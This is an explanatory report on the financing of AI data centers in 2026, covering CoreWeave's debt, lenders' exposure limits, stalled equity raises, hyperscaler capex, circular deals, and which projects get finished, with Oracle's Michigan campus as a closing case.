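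The gap is also new. In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave sold unsecured bonds at 9.0% and took out a chip loan at 4 percentage points over SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight lending, according to Business Wire. The loan's rate was a little over 8% at the time, so the bonds cost less than one percentage point more.

CoreWeave's debt rose from $21.4 billion at the start of 2026 to $46.9 billion at the end of September, with $10.6 billion due within twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026). Its interest expense was $846 million in the third quarter, about four times its operating income, and CoreWeave (2026) expects to pay between $1.05 billion and $1.15 billion in the fourth.

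Holders of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds remain worried even though the company has plenty of customers. Its third-quarter revenue was up 168% from a year earlier, and it had $132.5 billion of contracted future sales. Its chief executive argues that the cash from existing contracts is enough to repay the debt. Nvidia has also agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, in a deal that runs through April 2032, as The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* reports.

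CoreWeave says it will not sell more of those bonds at current yields. It can manage without them only if secured loans cover nearly all of its spending. A Wells Fargo analyst expects capital expenditure of as much as $66 billion in 2027. If loans covered 90% of that, CoreWeave would need to find $6.6 billion elsewhere. It expects about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits within three months, and up to $5 billion of new debt at the parent company through 2027, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Those two sources would be enough. If loans covered only 70%, it would need $19.8 billion, more than the two would provide. Cash from operations, about $2 billion in the third quarter, would help, but the company also has old debt to repay.

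This is also why estimates of CoreWeave's funding needs vary so much. Bernstein's analysts think it needs $76 billion of new financing to deliver what it has already sold. Goldman Sachs estimates $22.9 billion if customers prepay 20% of their contracts, and $36.7 billion if they prepay nothing.

Contract-backed loans have covered between 70% and 100% of the relevant spending, according to Toyo Keizai's *エヌビディアも出資するAIクラウドのコアウィーブが｢無担保社債に頼らない資金計画｣を提示* (2026). Since CoreWeave went public, interest rates on these loans have ranged from 2.25 to 5.5 points over SOFR. Rates are near the bottom of that range when the contracts are with investment-grade customers and near the top when they are with AI developers. Even the highest rate is below 10% at current SOFR levels. On a five-year loan, the 3.25-point difference between the lowest and highest rates adds about 9% to the yearly payments, so a neocloud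 can still borrow to serve an AI developer, but the developer's computing gets somewhat more expensive.

Lenders are most likely to refuse companies that need unsecured debt: neoclouds without long contracts, builders without tenants, and companies that have a contract but can't pay their own share of the cost. Xataka, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and similar companies sold almost no bonds for several weeks this autumn.

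### When offering more interest does not help

Some borrowers can still raise money by paying higher interest rates. By late October, at least 18 data center financings carried yields of 10% or more. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reports that Volta, a neocloud, borrowed $5 billion at more than 11% for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway, and that lenders also obtained a provision tied to credit ratings.

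Blackstone tried to raise $800 million in late October for QTS, an investment-grade company it owns, and got about $300 million three weeks later, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Junk, Now Investment Grade* (2026). Price was part of the difficulty. QTS paid 245 basis points over the benchmark on the $100 million it sold as notes, compared with initial talk of about 162.5 for a longer bond in April. Blackstone refused to go much higher because investors would then have demanded more on its other debt. But some investors could not buy more at any price because they already held too much QTS debt.

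Funds and banks limit how much they lend to any one borrower or industry. In Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, the head of technology lending at a large European bank said the bank was close to its limit for the sector. It could make room by selling existing loans, but a sale can take five months. Some insurers, which take over part of the risk on such loans, had reported months earlier that they were also at or near their limits.

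Backstops may make this worse. A fund that owns Google's bonds and lends to several builders whose rent Google has guaranteed is relying on Google in every case. If it counts all of that toward its limit for Google, it may have to turn down the next Google-backed project even if it has no doubts about Google. A Citadel analyst quoted by Bloomberg warned in October that the difficulty might become finding buyers for debt that depends on the same few guarantors.

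QTS probably did not have to stop any construction, because it wanted the $800 million to replace an existing bank loan, and that loan stays in place. But until it is repaid, the same banks have less to lend to the next borrower.

Other lenders refuse because of the contract or the collateral. One hedge fund refused to finance a data center because the customer could leave if construction ran more than three months late. Investors became more worried about such clauses in September, when Oracle tried to defer payments on a delayed site in New Mexico. The chief executive of Ares, a large investment firm, said the firm would not lend against chips because he could not judge how quickly they lose value.

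That last objection could become more important. JPMorgan's strategists expect the industry to need four times as much financing for chips as for buildings and their power supply by 2031, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026). In November, Goldman Sachs and Apollo began offering investors a $40 billion loan for SpaceX's chips, the largest of its kind. The offering will test how many lenders share Ares's view.

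### How much lenders still provided

Despite this, AI companies have borrowed more in 2026 than ever before. Goldman Sachs counted five AI-related bond sales totaling $67 billion since October 29, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*, which summarizes a CNBC report of November 6. These sales took place while QTS was struggling to raise less than $1 billion.

Totals for the year depend heavily on what each source includes:

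| Source of the count | What it covers | Total for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morgan Stanley | AI companies' debt, to September | $466 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | All AI debt, to November 3 | $687 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers only, to November 3 | $296 billion |
| JPMorgan | Investment-grade AI bonds, reported November 25 | $368 billion |
| LSEG | AI-related debt, reported December 2 | over $500 billion |
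| LSEG | Hyperscalers only, reported December 2 | $279 billion |

LSEG's totals are lower than Goldman's even though Reuters published them a month later, so the difference between them doesn't measure how lending changed in November. Their hyperscaler totals are similar, though. Goldman had earlier expected hyperscalers to borrow $250 billion in all of 2026, according to Inc. Russia (2026), which reports the bank's figures to November 3.

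Banks expect borrowing to grow again in 2027. Goldman forecasts $440 billion of hyperscaler debt and another $300 billion for individual projects. Bank of America forecasts $685 billion of public and private AI debt, up 31% from 2026, then a drop to $531 billion in 2028. JPMorgan expects $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, plus roughly $90 billion to $100 billion of riskier and asset-backed debt.

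The fall that Bank of America forecasts for 2028 could happen because hyperscalers need to borrow less, not because lenders refuse. Brill expects the hyperscalers to spend about $200 billion more than their businesses bring in during 2027, and to cover their own spending again by 2029. BofA Global Research's outlook for 2027, published in December, assumes no substantial AI slowdown.

These forecasts are uncertain. In March, Bank of America raised its 2026 forecast for hyperscaler debt from $140 billion to $175 billion, according to CNA's *Analysts revise AI hyperscaler debt forecasts after Amazon bond sale* (2026), and the companies have since borrowed far more than that. The banks' recent forecasts have therefore been too low, but they made them when lenders were eager. A forecast of $300 billion in project debt also depends on investors buying it, and project bonds are among those whose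 prices have fallen most.

The high totals are good evidence that the largest companies can still borrow, but much weaker evidence about everyone else. They count only the deals that close, and five very large bonds can keep the total high even when many smaller deals fail. Hyperscaler borrowing may even make it harder for smaller builders to borrow by using up investors' exposure limits. US Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh has said that heavy bond sales by technology companies are also helping to push up Treasury yields.

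JPMorgan thinks debt markets are approaching their capacity. It expects the industry to spend $7 trillion between 2027 and 2031, and $2.9 trillion of that would have to come from the owners themselves, mostly from the hyperscalers' cash flow. If debt covers the rest, lenders would fund about 59% of the total, well below the share CoreWeave is counting on.

The same strategists say that most of the capacity due in 2027 is already funded and that "funding in 2027 is really for 2028". If lenders remain cautious next year, the shortfall would mostly affect data centers that developers expected to use in 2028.

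## When share prices fall

If lenders don't provide enough money, a company has to raise the rest as equity, which gives investors part ownership and never has to be repaid. Equity became harder to raise in the autumn of 2026. Nvidia's shares lost 25.5% in November, and the Nasdaq had its worst November since the 2008 financial crisis, according to CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává*.

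A lower share price can slow construction even though it takes no cash out of the company. This can happen if the company was about to sell new shares, if its shareholders demand lower spending in response, or if other companies were counting on the value of shares they own.

### Selling shares in a falling market

A company that sells new shares gives the buyers part of itself. How large a part depends on the value that the two sides agree on:

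buyers' share = money raised / (value before the sale + money raised)

In September OpenAI was looking to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would have given the new investors 2.1% of the company. *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* (Rai, 2026) reports that some investors resisted that price, and that OpenAI had lowered it to $1.25 trillion by late October. At the lower valuation, $30 billion would have bought 2.3%, so the price cut did little harm to OpenAI's existing shareholders.

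The amount of money matters more. OpenAI soon reduced its target to $20 billion and had secured $11 billion of that, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (2026). It was still trying to complete the round on December 4. The missing $10 billion would pay for roughly 0.8 to 1.4 GW for a year at the long-term rents neoclouds charge, or cover a little under three months of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026.

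Some investors had already put a lot of money into AI companies, and others wanted to wait until Anthropic had priced its shares. But the $1.25 trillion valuation was still 47% higher than OpenAI's valuation in its previous round, in March. OpenAI might have raised the full $30 billion at the March valuation, so the smaller round is only weak evidence that the money wasn't available.

OpenAI had also considered a 2026 initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, but postponed it before the October sell-off. In late September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026).

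The delay may also have had a financial reason. In June, advisers had reportedly told OpenAI to delay its IPO until 2027 or accept a valuation below $1 trillion. SpaceX's newly listed shares had just fallen from $202 to $153, and the advisers doubted that small investors would pay a high price for OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Timeline Slips?* (2026). The delay left OpenAI dependent on private investors when the sell-off came.

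A builder that fails to raise equity can have to delay construction worth several times the missing amount. If lenders cover 80% of a project's cost, each $1 billion of equity supports $5 billion of construction. A failed $5 billion share sale could therefore delay projects worth $25 billion.

On October 9, Firmus, an Australian company that rents Nvidia chips to OpenAI and Meta, withdrew an IPO intended to raise about $5 billion. Some of the money would have bought chips for a site in Batam, Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus shelves IPO, eyes private funding*. Firmus had planned to spend 4.4 billion Australian dollars of the proceeds (about US$3.1 billion) on servers and their deployment, according to Information Age's *Australian data centre company Firmus scraps ASX float*.

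Firmus blamed market volatility, but it also had problems of its own. Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Firmus scraps $5 bn Australia IPO amid growing AI scrutiny*, a Reuters report, says investors began pulling orders after a partner revealed that a joint plan for 1.6 GW of data centers was no longer going ahead. Existing shareholders would also have been free to sell more than half of the company's stock on the first day of trading.

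Firmus wanted a valuation of $30.6 billion, nearly triple its valuation in August. Its advisers reportedly tested half that amount, still well above the August figure, but the board decided the terms on offer undervalued the company. Firmus is now looking for private money instead.

SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, is developing a very large data center in Ohio for OpenAI. The company published its IPO prospectus in early September and hoped to list that month. By October 22 it was considering a delay to December or 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. It had $430 billion of future contracts, but investors had become less interested in data center companies after CoreWeave's bond yields jumped, as 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026) explains.

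Then, during the worst November for technology shares in 18 years, Anthropic held the largest IPO in history. CzechCrunch put the proceeds at more than $100 billion. The Associated Press put the base offering at about $81 billion, so the higher figure probably includes shares sold beyond the base offering. Even the lower figure is four times what OpenAI was struggling to raise.

Investors will still buy a huge amount of AI equity, but they have become much choosier about which companies they back. Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly, while Firmus was asking investors to pay for data centers it had not yet built. Anthropic's sale may also have made it harder for the others to raise money, since funds that bought its shares had less left for OpenAI or SB Energy.

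### Shareholders and the 2027 budgets

The largest cloud companies could keep building for some time without selling new shares. Their shareholders can still object, because money spent on chips can't go to dividends or share buybacks. Executives have a reason to listen, since much of their pay is in shares. But the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes, so outside shareholders at those companies can complain or sell but can't easily force a change.

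Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in late October, "We continue to expect our capex to increase significantly in 2027" (TheWrap, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, 2026). She promised details with the fourth-quarter results. Comparable statements from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are harder to find, so the table gives all four companies' capex plans for 2026, in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capex.

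| Company | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Planned capex, 2026 | Shares after results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 | Down 13% |
| Amazon | about 75 | Negative | about 220 | Down 7% |
| Meta | nearly 35 | −2.1 | 135–145 | Down 7% |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 | about 175 | Little changed |

Amazon's quarterly figure is the four companies' $207 billion total, from Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), minus the other three companies' figures. The 2026 plans for Amazon and Microsoft are from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

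Microsoft was the only one of the four with cash left over. It also spent less than the $50.7 billion in capex that analysts had forecast, according to Ynet (2026). This is consistent with shareholders punishing heavy spending, but Alphabet's 13% fall also had other causes. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that Alphabet's revenue and profit both missed expectations, mainly because advertising was weaker than analysts had forecast.

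Meta is a better example. Its revenue grew 26% and beat expectations, yet its shares fell more than 7% the next day, according to finanzen.at's *Should Investors Buy the Meta Platforms Dip?* (2026). Even here, spending was only part of the bad news, since legal settlements costing billions also reduced profit, according to Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026).

Investors' attitudes had changed earlier in the year, between the April and July results. In April, Alphabet and Meta each added $10 billion to their 2026 budgets. Alphabet's shares rose 6.6% because its cloud business was growing fast, while Meta's fell more than 6%, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). In July, Alphabet added another $15 billion and reported a record profit, but its shares fell more than 7%, according to The Daily Upside's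 *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). Its shares also fell in October, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled in the third quarter.

So far the pressure has affected share prices much more than spending. The four companies together expect to spend $232 billion in the fourth quarter, 12% more than in the third. Bank of America thinks the hyperscalers' capex could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses would bring in.

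A promise to spend more in 2027 than in 2026 doesn't mean that quarterly spending will keep rising. If shareholders persuaded the four companies to hold spending at the fourth quarter's $232 billion throughout 2027, the total for the year would still be a record $928 billion, 24% more than the roughly $750 billion the companies expect to spend in 2026.

A sudden cut in spending would be difficult in any case. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Meta has about $825 billion. Not all of this is for AI chips and buildings, and the companies could probably renegotiate some of it, but they can't cancel it after one bad week in the stock market.

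Alphabet and Meta are also raising equity. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion and sold $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Days after its results, Meta launched a $35 billion sale of ordinary shares and convertible preferred shares. It also plans to sell up to $60 billion more on the open market, probably from early 2027, as Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026) reports.

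After a 13% fall in its share price, a company has to issue 15% more shares to raise the same amount. Alphabet can afford this, since it ended September with $265 billion in cash and securities. But issuing more shares further dilutes its existing shareholders, which gives them another reason to object to the next budget.

### How a loss can travel around a circular deal

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's new shares. All three supply Meta with chips, so some of that money could come back to them as orders. This circular financing helps a customer keep buying when other investors hesitate, but it also means that a supplier can lose an investment and a customer at the same time.

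SB Energy's planned IPO is a more complicated example, because its customers are also its investors:

| Company | What it puts in | What it gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SoftBank | $500 million, alongside OpenAI | Control of SB Energy and leased capacity |
| OpenAI | $500 million, alongside SoftBank | A stake, a 1.2 GW campus in Texas and the Ohio site |
| Nvidia | $3 billion, through transactions tied to the IPO | A stake, and possibly chip orders |

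CNA's *SoftBank hires banks for US IPOs of SB Energy* (2026) reports the investments by SoftBank and OpenAI. The Jiji news agency's *SoftBank-Linked SB Energy Files for U.S. IPO* reports Nvidia's investment, based on the prospectus. SoftBank is also one of the largest shareholders in OpenAI.

If OpenAI's revenue disappointed and investors cut its valuation from $1.25 trillion back to last March's $852 billion, an investor with a 10% stake would lose about $40 billion on paper. A loss like that would leave SoftBank with less to borrow against and less to invest in SB Energy.

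SB Energy would have a second problem, because it is counting on rent from OpenAI and SoftBank. Bad news about OpenAI makes those leases look less safe, so new investors offer less for SB Energy's shares. If SB Energy then cancels the IPO, it would not get the $5 billion to $7 billion it hoped to raise, and it may not get Nvidia's $3 billion either. With lenders covering 80% of the cost, the IPO money would have supported $25 billion to $35 billion of construction.

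The loss in turn hurts OpenAI. Its data centers open late, which limits how many customers it can serve, and its stake in SB Energy is worth less. Nvidia may sell fewer chips for those sites, which would lower its share price and leave it with less to invest in the next customer.

Only parts of this sequence have happened. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 10% on December 4, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*, and in October SB Energy was already considering a delay. Neither shows whether work in Texas or Ohio has slowed. The companies could also stop the sequence. For example, SoftBank could sell other assets, or Nvidia could invest without waiting for an IPO.

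Whether a paper loss does damage depends a lot on who suffers it. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter, partly because SpaceX's share price fell. The loss reduced its reported profit but used none of its cash. An investor that has borrowed against its shares is in a much worse position, because the lender can demand repayment when the price drops. The investor may then have to sell, which pushes the price down further. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) listed such forced selling as one way borrowing could worsen an AI slump, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

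*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarizes the IMF's review of 14 circular deals made since 2023. Investors and lenders provided about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. That is 46 cents of debt for each dollar of promised revenue, but the revenue also has to pay for electricity, staff and new chips, and many of the companies making the promises don't yet earn enough to keep them.

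### What the IMF and the Bank of England fear

In April 2026 the IMF wrote that the danger circular financing posed to financial stability appeared "modest currently". By October it was more worried. Its *World Economic Outlook* that month included a scenario in which people lower their expectations of AI. In that scenario, companies cut investment sharply, share prices fall, borrowing gets harder, and the effects spread between countries (The Irish Times, 2026). World output is 1.1% lower by 2028, and US output is 1.8% lower.

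In January the IMF had estimated that an AI correction would take about 0.4 percentage points off global growth, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. That estimate is for the rate of growth, while the larger October estimate is for the level of output after several years, so the difference between them doesn't by itself mean that the IMF thinks the danger has tripled.

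The scenario models economic output, not training compute, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other. The US economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year, so a 1.8% loss is at least $540 billion. Some of that would come from households spending less after their shares fell. But canceling an order for imported chips hardly reduces US output, because imports don't count toward it. The drop in AI capex could therefore be smaller than the loss of output, or much larger.

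A recession would also hurt companies that aren't involved in circular deals. Google and Meta pay for much of their computing with advertising revenue, and advertisers usually cut their budgets when sales are weak. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that governments have less room to help than in past crises because their debts and borrowing costs are already high.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that the bank estimates the hyperscalers' debt and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Off-balance-sheet commitments are obligations that don't appear in a company's reported debt, such as leases that haven't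 started.

Four trillion dollars is more than five times what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend on capex in 2026. The figure is most useful as a measure of how much others would be owed if the hyperscalers' plans went wrong. It is not a forecast of losses, since the companies will get usable data centers for most of that money and have large profits to pay for it.

### How far the selling has spread

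The same report found that spillovers between markets had been limited so far, although some market moves had been larger than they would have been without existing weaknesses such as heavy borrowing. The bank published it eight days before the biggest test, when investors reacted to the news that OpenAI had missed its revenue plan. *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026) gives the changes in share prices on December 4:

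| Company | Change | Connection to OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave | −12.2% | Rents computing capacity to it |
| Oracle | −9.4% | Is building data centers for it |
| AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia | about −8% each | Make chips for AI data centers |
| Microsoft | −3.7% | Owns shares in it and rents capacity to it |
| Alphabet | −2.2% | Competes with it |
| Amazon | −1.7% | Rents capacity to it, and to Anthropic |
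| Meta | −0.3% | Has little business with it |
| Anthropic | +4.1% | Competes with it |

Broadly, the more a company depended on OpenAI, the more its shares fell. Anthropic closed at a record high, so investors seem to have expected it to gain some of the customers OpenAI was losing. (Amazon is an exception to the pattern, since it too has a very large contract with OpenAI and its shares barely moved.)

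The chipmakers' losses are harder to attribute to one customer's problems. If Anthropic took over OpenAI's customers, it would need chips to serve them, and Nvidia's sales would not change much. Nvidia had troubles of its own that week, including a postponed quarterly report. But AMD and Broadcom fell by almost exactly as much, which suggests investors were also worried about how many chips the whole industry would buy.

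A similar sell-off in April followed an earlier report that OpenAI had missed its targets. Nvidia was down about 2.4% that afternoon and Oracle 3.4%, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Row Hits Chip Stocks*. Both fell roughly three times as far in December on the same kind of news, so investors had become much more nervous by then.

Share prices outside technology, however, changed very little. The Nasdaq 100 closed 2.6% lower on December 4, and the broader S&P 500 closed 1.5% lower. *KI-Schock über Nacht* reports that futures on the Dow Jones index of large US companies were down only 0.3% that morning, and those on Germany's DAX were flat. Korean shares fell 5%, but memory chip makers are a large part of that market.

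Banks look fairly safe as well. The IMF tested them against a hypothetical downturn that combined an AI slowdown with trouble in bond markets, and found that the global banking system would withstand it. But banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets would see their capital fall below regulatory limits. Those banks would probably have to lend less, including to data center builders.

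## Which data center projects stop and which get finished

When money becomes scarce, developers mostly drop projects they have not started building. They are much more likely to finish a half-built data center, because completing it costs less than building one from scratch and the finished building earns the same rent.

### From announcement to chips

The table describes a typical campus of about a gigawatt. The stages often overlap, and some developers start construction before they have all the money.

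| Stage | Money already spent | Cost of stopping | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement | Almost none | Embarrassment | Developer |
| Land and permits | Land, lawyers, planning | Small if the land keeps its value | Developer and local government |
| Power agreement | Deposits on equipment and connections | Deposits and cancellation fees | Developer, utility and regulators |
| Signed tenant | Design and site preparation | The future rent | Tenant and developer |
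| Financing | Advisers' fees | The lease, if the delay breaks its deadline | Lenders and shareholders |
| Construction | A growing part of $11–13 billion | An unfinished building and its debt | Builder, lenders and tenant |
| Chip installation | The buildings, plus part of $17–38 billion for computers | Rent on empty space, canceled chip orders | Tenant and its lenders |

Companies announce many more data centers than they build, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which tracks building sites with satellite images.

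Land costs more, but a developer can keep or resell it. In 2026 Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, where it planned four data center buildings. After residents objected, it promised never to build data centers there, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. Amazon will use most of the land for housing and other development and is giving the county land and cash worth about $70 million.

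Developers have to order power equipment years in advance. SoftBank lost $3.7 billion when it canceled orders for gas turbines with more than 13 GW of capacity (Tom's Hardware, *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*). That is about $285 million per gigawatt, less than 1% of what a finished campus costs per gigawatt.

Losing a tenant usually stops a project because lenders want to see a lease. In August 2026 the developer Fermi agreed to lease up to 650 MW at its Texas campus to TensorWave, a neocloud. They missed the deadline to complete the deal, which left Fermi without a tenant. An unnamed hyperscaler has since promised to prepay $200 million toward 600 MW, partly to bring power to the site, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. The hyperscaler has not yet signed a lease, so it could still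 withdraw.

In June, the builder Crusoe paused a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming. Crusoe said the customer had asked for the pause, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Collins's *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan* (2026) reports that Crusoe had failed to win customers including Google.

### When it pays to finish

Money already spent is gone whether or not the developer continues, so it shouldn't affect the decision. Suppose it would cost a further R to finish a project, and the finished project would be worth V, the most an investor would pay for its future income. Finishing gains the developer V − R. If stopping gains it nothing, it should continue when

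V > R

In practice, the developer may be able to sell the land and equipment for some amount L, and it may owe penalties P for breaking contracts. Stopping then gains it L − P, so it should continue when

V − R > L − P

Higher resale prices make stopping more attractive, and higher penalties make it less attractive.

Consider again the data center building that costs $1 billion and earns $120 million a year after running costs. If we ignore construction time and any income after 15 years, an investor who wants a 7% return would pay up to $1,093 million for that income, so the building is worth starting. If investors demand 12%, they would pay only $817 million, and the building isn't worth starting.

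Now suppose the required return rises from 7% to 12% after construction has begun. The table shows the developer's total loss, in millions of dollars, if an unfinished building has no resale value.

| Already spent | Left to spend | Total loss if it finishes | Total loss if it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 183 | 0 |
| 100 | 900 | 183 | 100 |
| 200 | 800 | 183 | 200 |
| 500 | 500 | 183 | 500 |

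The developer always loses $183 million if it finishes the project, but loses everything spent so far if it stops. So it should finish once it has spent more than $183 million, even though it would have been better off not starting.

A developer that should finish may still be unable to raise the cash. Suppose it has spent $500 million, $400 million of it borrowed, and needs another $500 million to finish a building that would be worth $817 million. If the old lenders collect their $400 million first, a new investor who puts in the $500 million gets back only $417 million, and so will refuse to invest. Economists call this debt overhang. The old lenders can solve it by accepting less or by letting the new investor collect first, and they have good reason to, because otherwise they would own part of an unfinished building.

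Cipher, a former Bitcoin miner, recently got more time to deliver a Texas site it is building for Fluidstack but agreed to cover the first $359 million of cost overruns, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*, which relays a Financial Times investigation. The changes required Cipher to put in about $750 million of additional equity. That makes sense if the lease is worth more than the extra cost.

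The value of finishing a project can also drop suddenly, because some tenants may leave if the builder is late. Nscale, a London-based neocloud, has a $45 billion agreement with Anthropic for a campus in West Virginia. Anthropic can end the agreement if Nscale misses its deadlines for financing or delivery. Cleanview found that construction of 720 MW there began in October, so the campus could lose its tenant after the builder has spent a lot.

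The decision to buy chips is partly separate from the decision to finish the building. A landlord will normally finish a building if the tenant has to pay rent on it. The tenant then decides whether to fill it with computers, which cost more than the building. If the tenant can't finance them, the data center is finished but does no computing.

### What the counts measure

None of the widely quoted figures counts projects that stopped for lack of money. RegLayer, a company that tracks regulation, counted at least 47 large US projects as delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, says all 47 fell through, but delayed projects may still open. When a project is blocked, the cause is usually a government decision rather than a lack of funding.

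In October, Bernstein analysts estimated that only about 35% of the planned US data center pipeline was credible. Developers haven't necessarily canceled the other 65%, which includes projects that never had a realistic chance.

The research firm Sightline Climate looked at 140 projects, totaling at least 16 GW, that were due to open in 2026 (Sims, 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*). Only about 5 GW was under construction, and Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the year's planned data centers to be late or canceled. Another 16 GW had no clear signs of progress beyond an announcement. Companies had scheduled more than 25 GW for 2027, of which less than 10 GW was under construction.

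Sightline mainly blamed shortages of power and electrical equipment. It also said construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so most of the 11 GW that builders had not started could not have opened in 2026 even with unlimited money.

*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae's count of US projects stopped by community pushback rose from seven in the third quarter of 2025 to 16 in the third quarter of 2026. Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion. Local governments rejected seven and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. Some of those five developers may also have had trouble raising money, but the count can't show that.

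Construction starts are more informative because they record what builders do. Cleanview dates each start to the month when foundation and steel work begins. Developers started 8.4 GW in the third quarter of 2026, down 28% from a record 11.7 GW in the second. This drop came before the October sell-off, so the sell-off can't have caused it. In October alone, starts recovered to 4.6 GW, the second-highest monthly total on record.

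Builders often raise money months before construction starts, so that recovery doesn't show that they can ignore the bond market. It will take several more months of data to see whether lenders' caution has reduced starts. Even then, its effect will be hard to separate from that of politics, because nine states, with 41% of planned US capacity, have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause on data centers. After the November elections, OpenAI discussed revising its expectations for capacity in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

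Totals for capacity under construction also depend heavily on definitions. Cleanview counts 58 GW in the United States and says the total has doubled in a year, which implies about 29 GW in late 2025. The property company CBRE counted 5.99 GW at the end of 2025, according to Business Report's *Is America’s data center boom slowing down?*. Comparing a figure from one with a later figure from the other would be misleading.

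### Oracle's campus in Michigan

The best-known case of a lender backing out involves Stargate, the $500 billion data center program that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced in January 2025. One of its sites, announced in October 2025, is in Saline Township, Michigan, where the developer Related Digital is building three data centers that Oracle will run for OpenAI.

That December, the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl, the main backer of Oracle's largest data centers, would not finance the site. Blue Owl was concerned about Oracle's AI spending and rising debt, according to Semafor's *Oracle stock falls over US data center funding troubles* (2025).

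Township officials had also at first rejected the land-use changes the site needed, and Blackstone paused its financing talks until the developer and the township reached an agreement late in the year. In January, TD Cowen analysts wrote that projects with Oracle as the tenant were having trouble raising money, according to Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal*.

Construction began in February anyway, two months before the financing was ready, according to The Star's *Related Digital secures financing for $16 billion Oracle data center in Michigan* (2026). State regulators had approved the power contract with conditions, but Michigan's attorney general was still appealing that decision in April, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026).

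Related Digital (2026) announced on April 24 that it had secured $16 billion. Blackstone put in $2 billion, half of what it had first considered, and investors bought $14 billion of bonds, including about $10 billion bought by the asset manager PIMCO. Lenders had demanded that Oracle's lease be take-or-pay. The bonds pay 7.5% and mature in 2045, according to the law firm Paul Hastings (2026). At that rate, the interest is $1.05 billion a year.

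Blue Owl's refusal therefore changed who paid and on what terms, but it had no apparent effect on the schedule. The developers said in April that the project was on time. Cleanview dates the start of the first building to May, the second to June and the third to October.

The $16 billion probably doesn't include the computers. The campus will have a capacity of 1,383 MW, according to CBS News' *$16 billion data center campus in Saline Township secures financing, construction underway*. The $16 billion therefore comes to $11.6 billion per gigawatt, about the usual cost of buildings, power equipment and cooling. *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break* (Braddock, 2026) reports that by July the estimate for the whole project had risen to more than $43 billion. The extra $27 billion is a plausible price for the computers, which still need financing.

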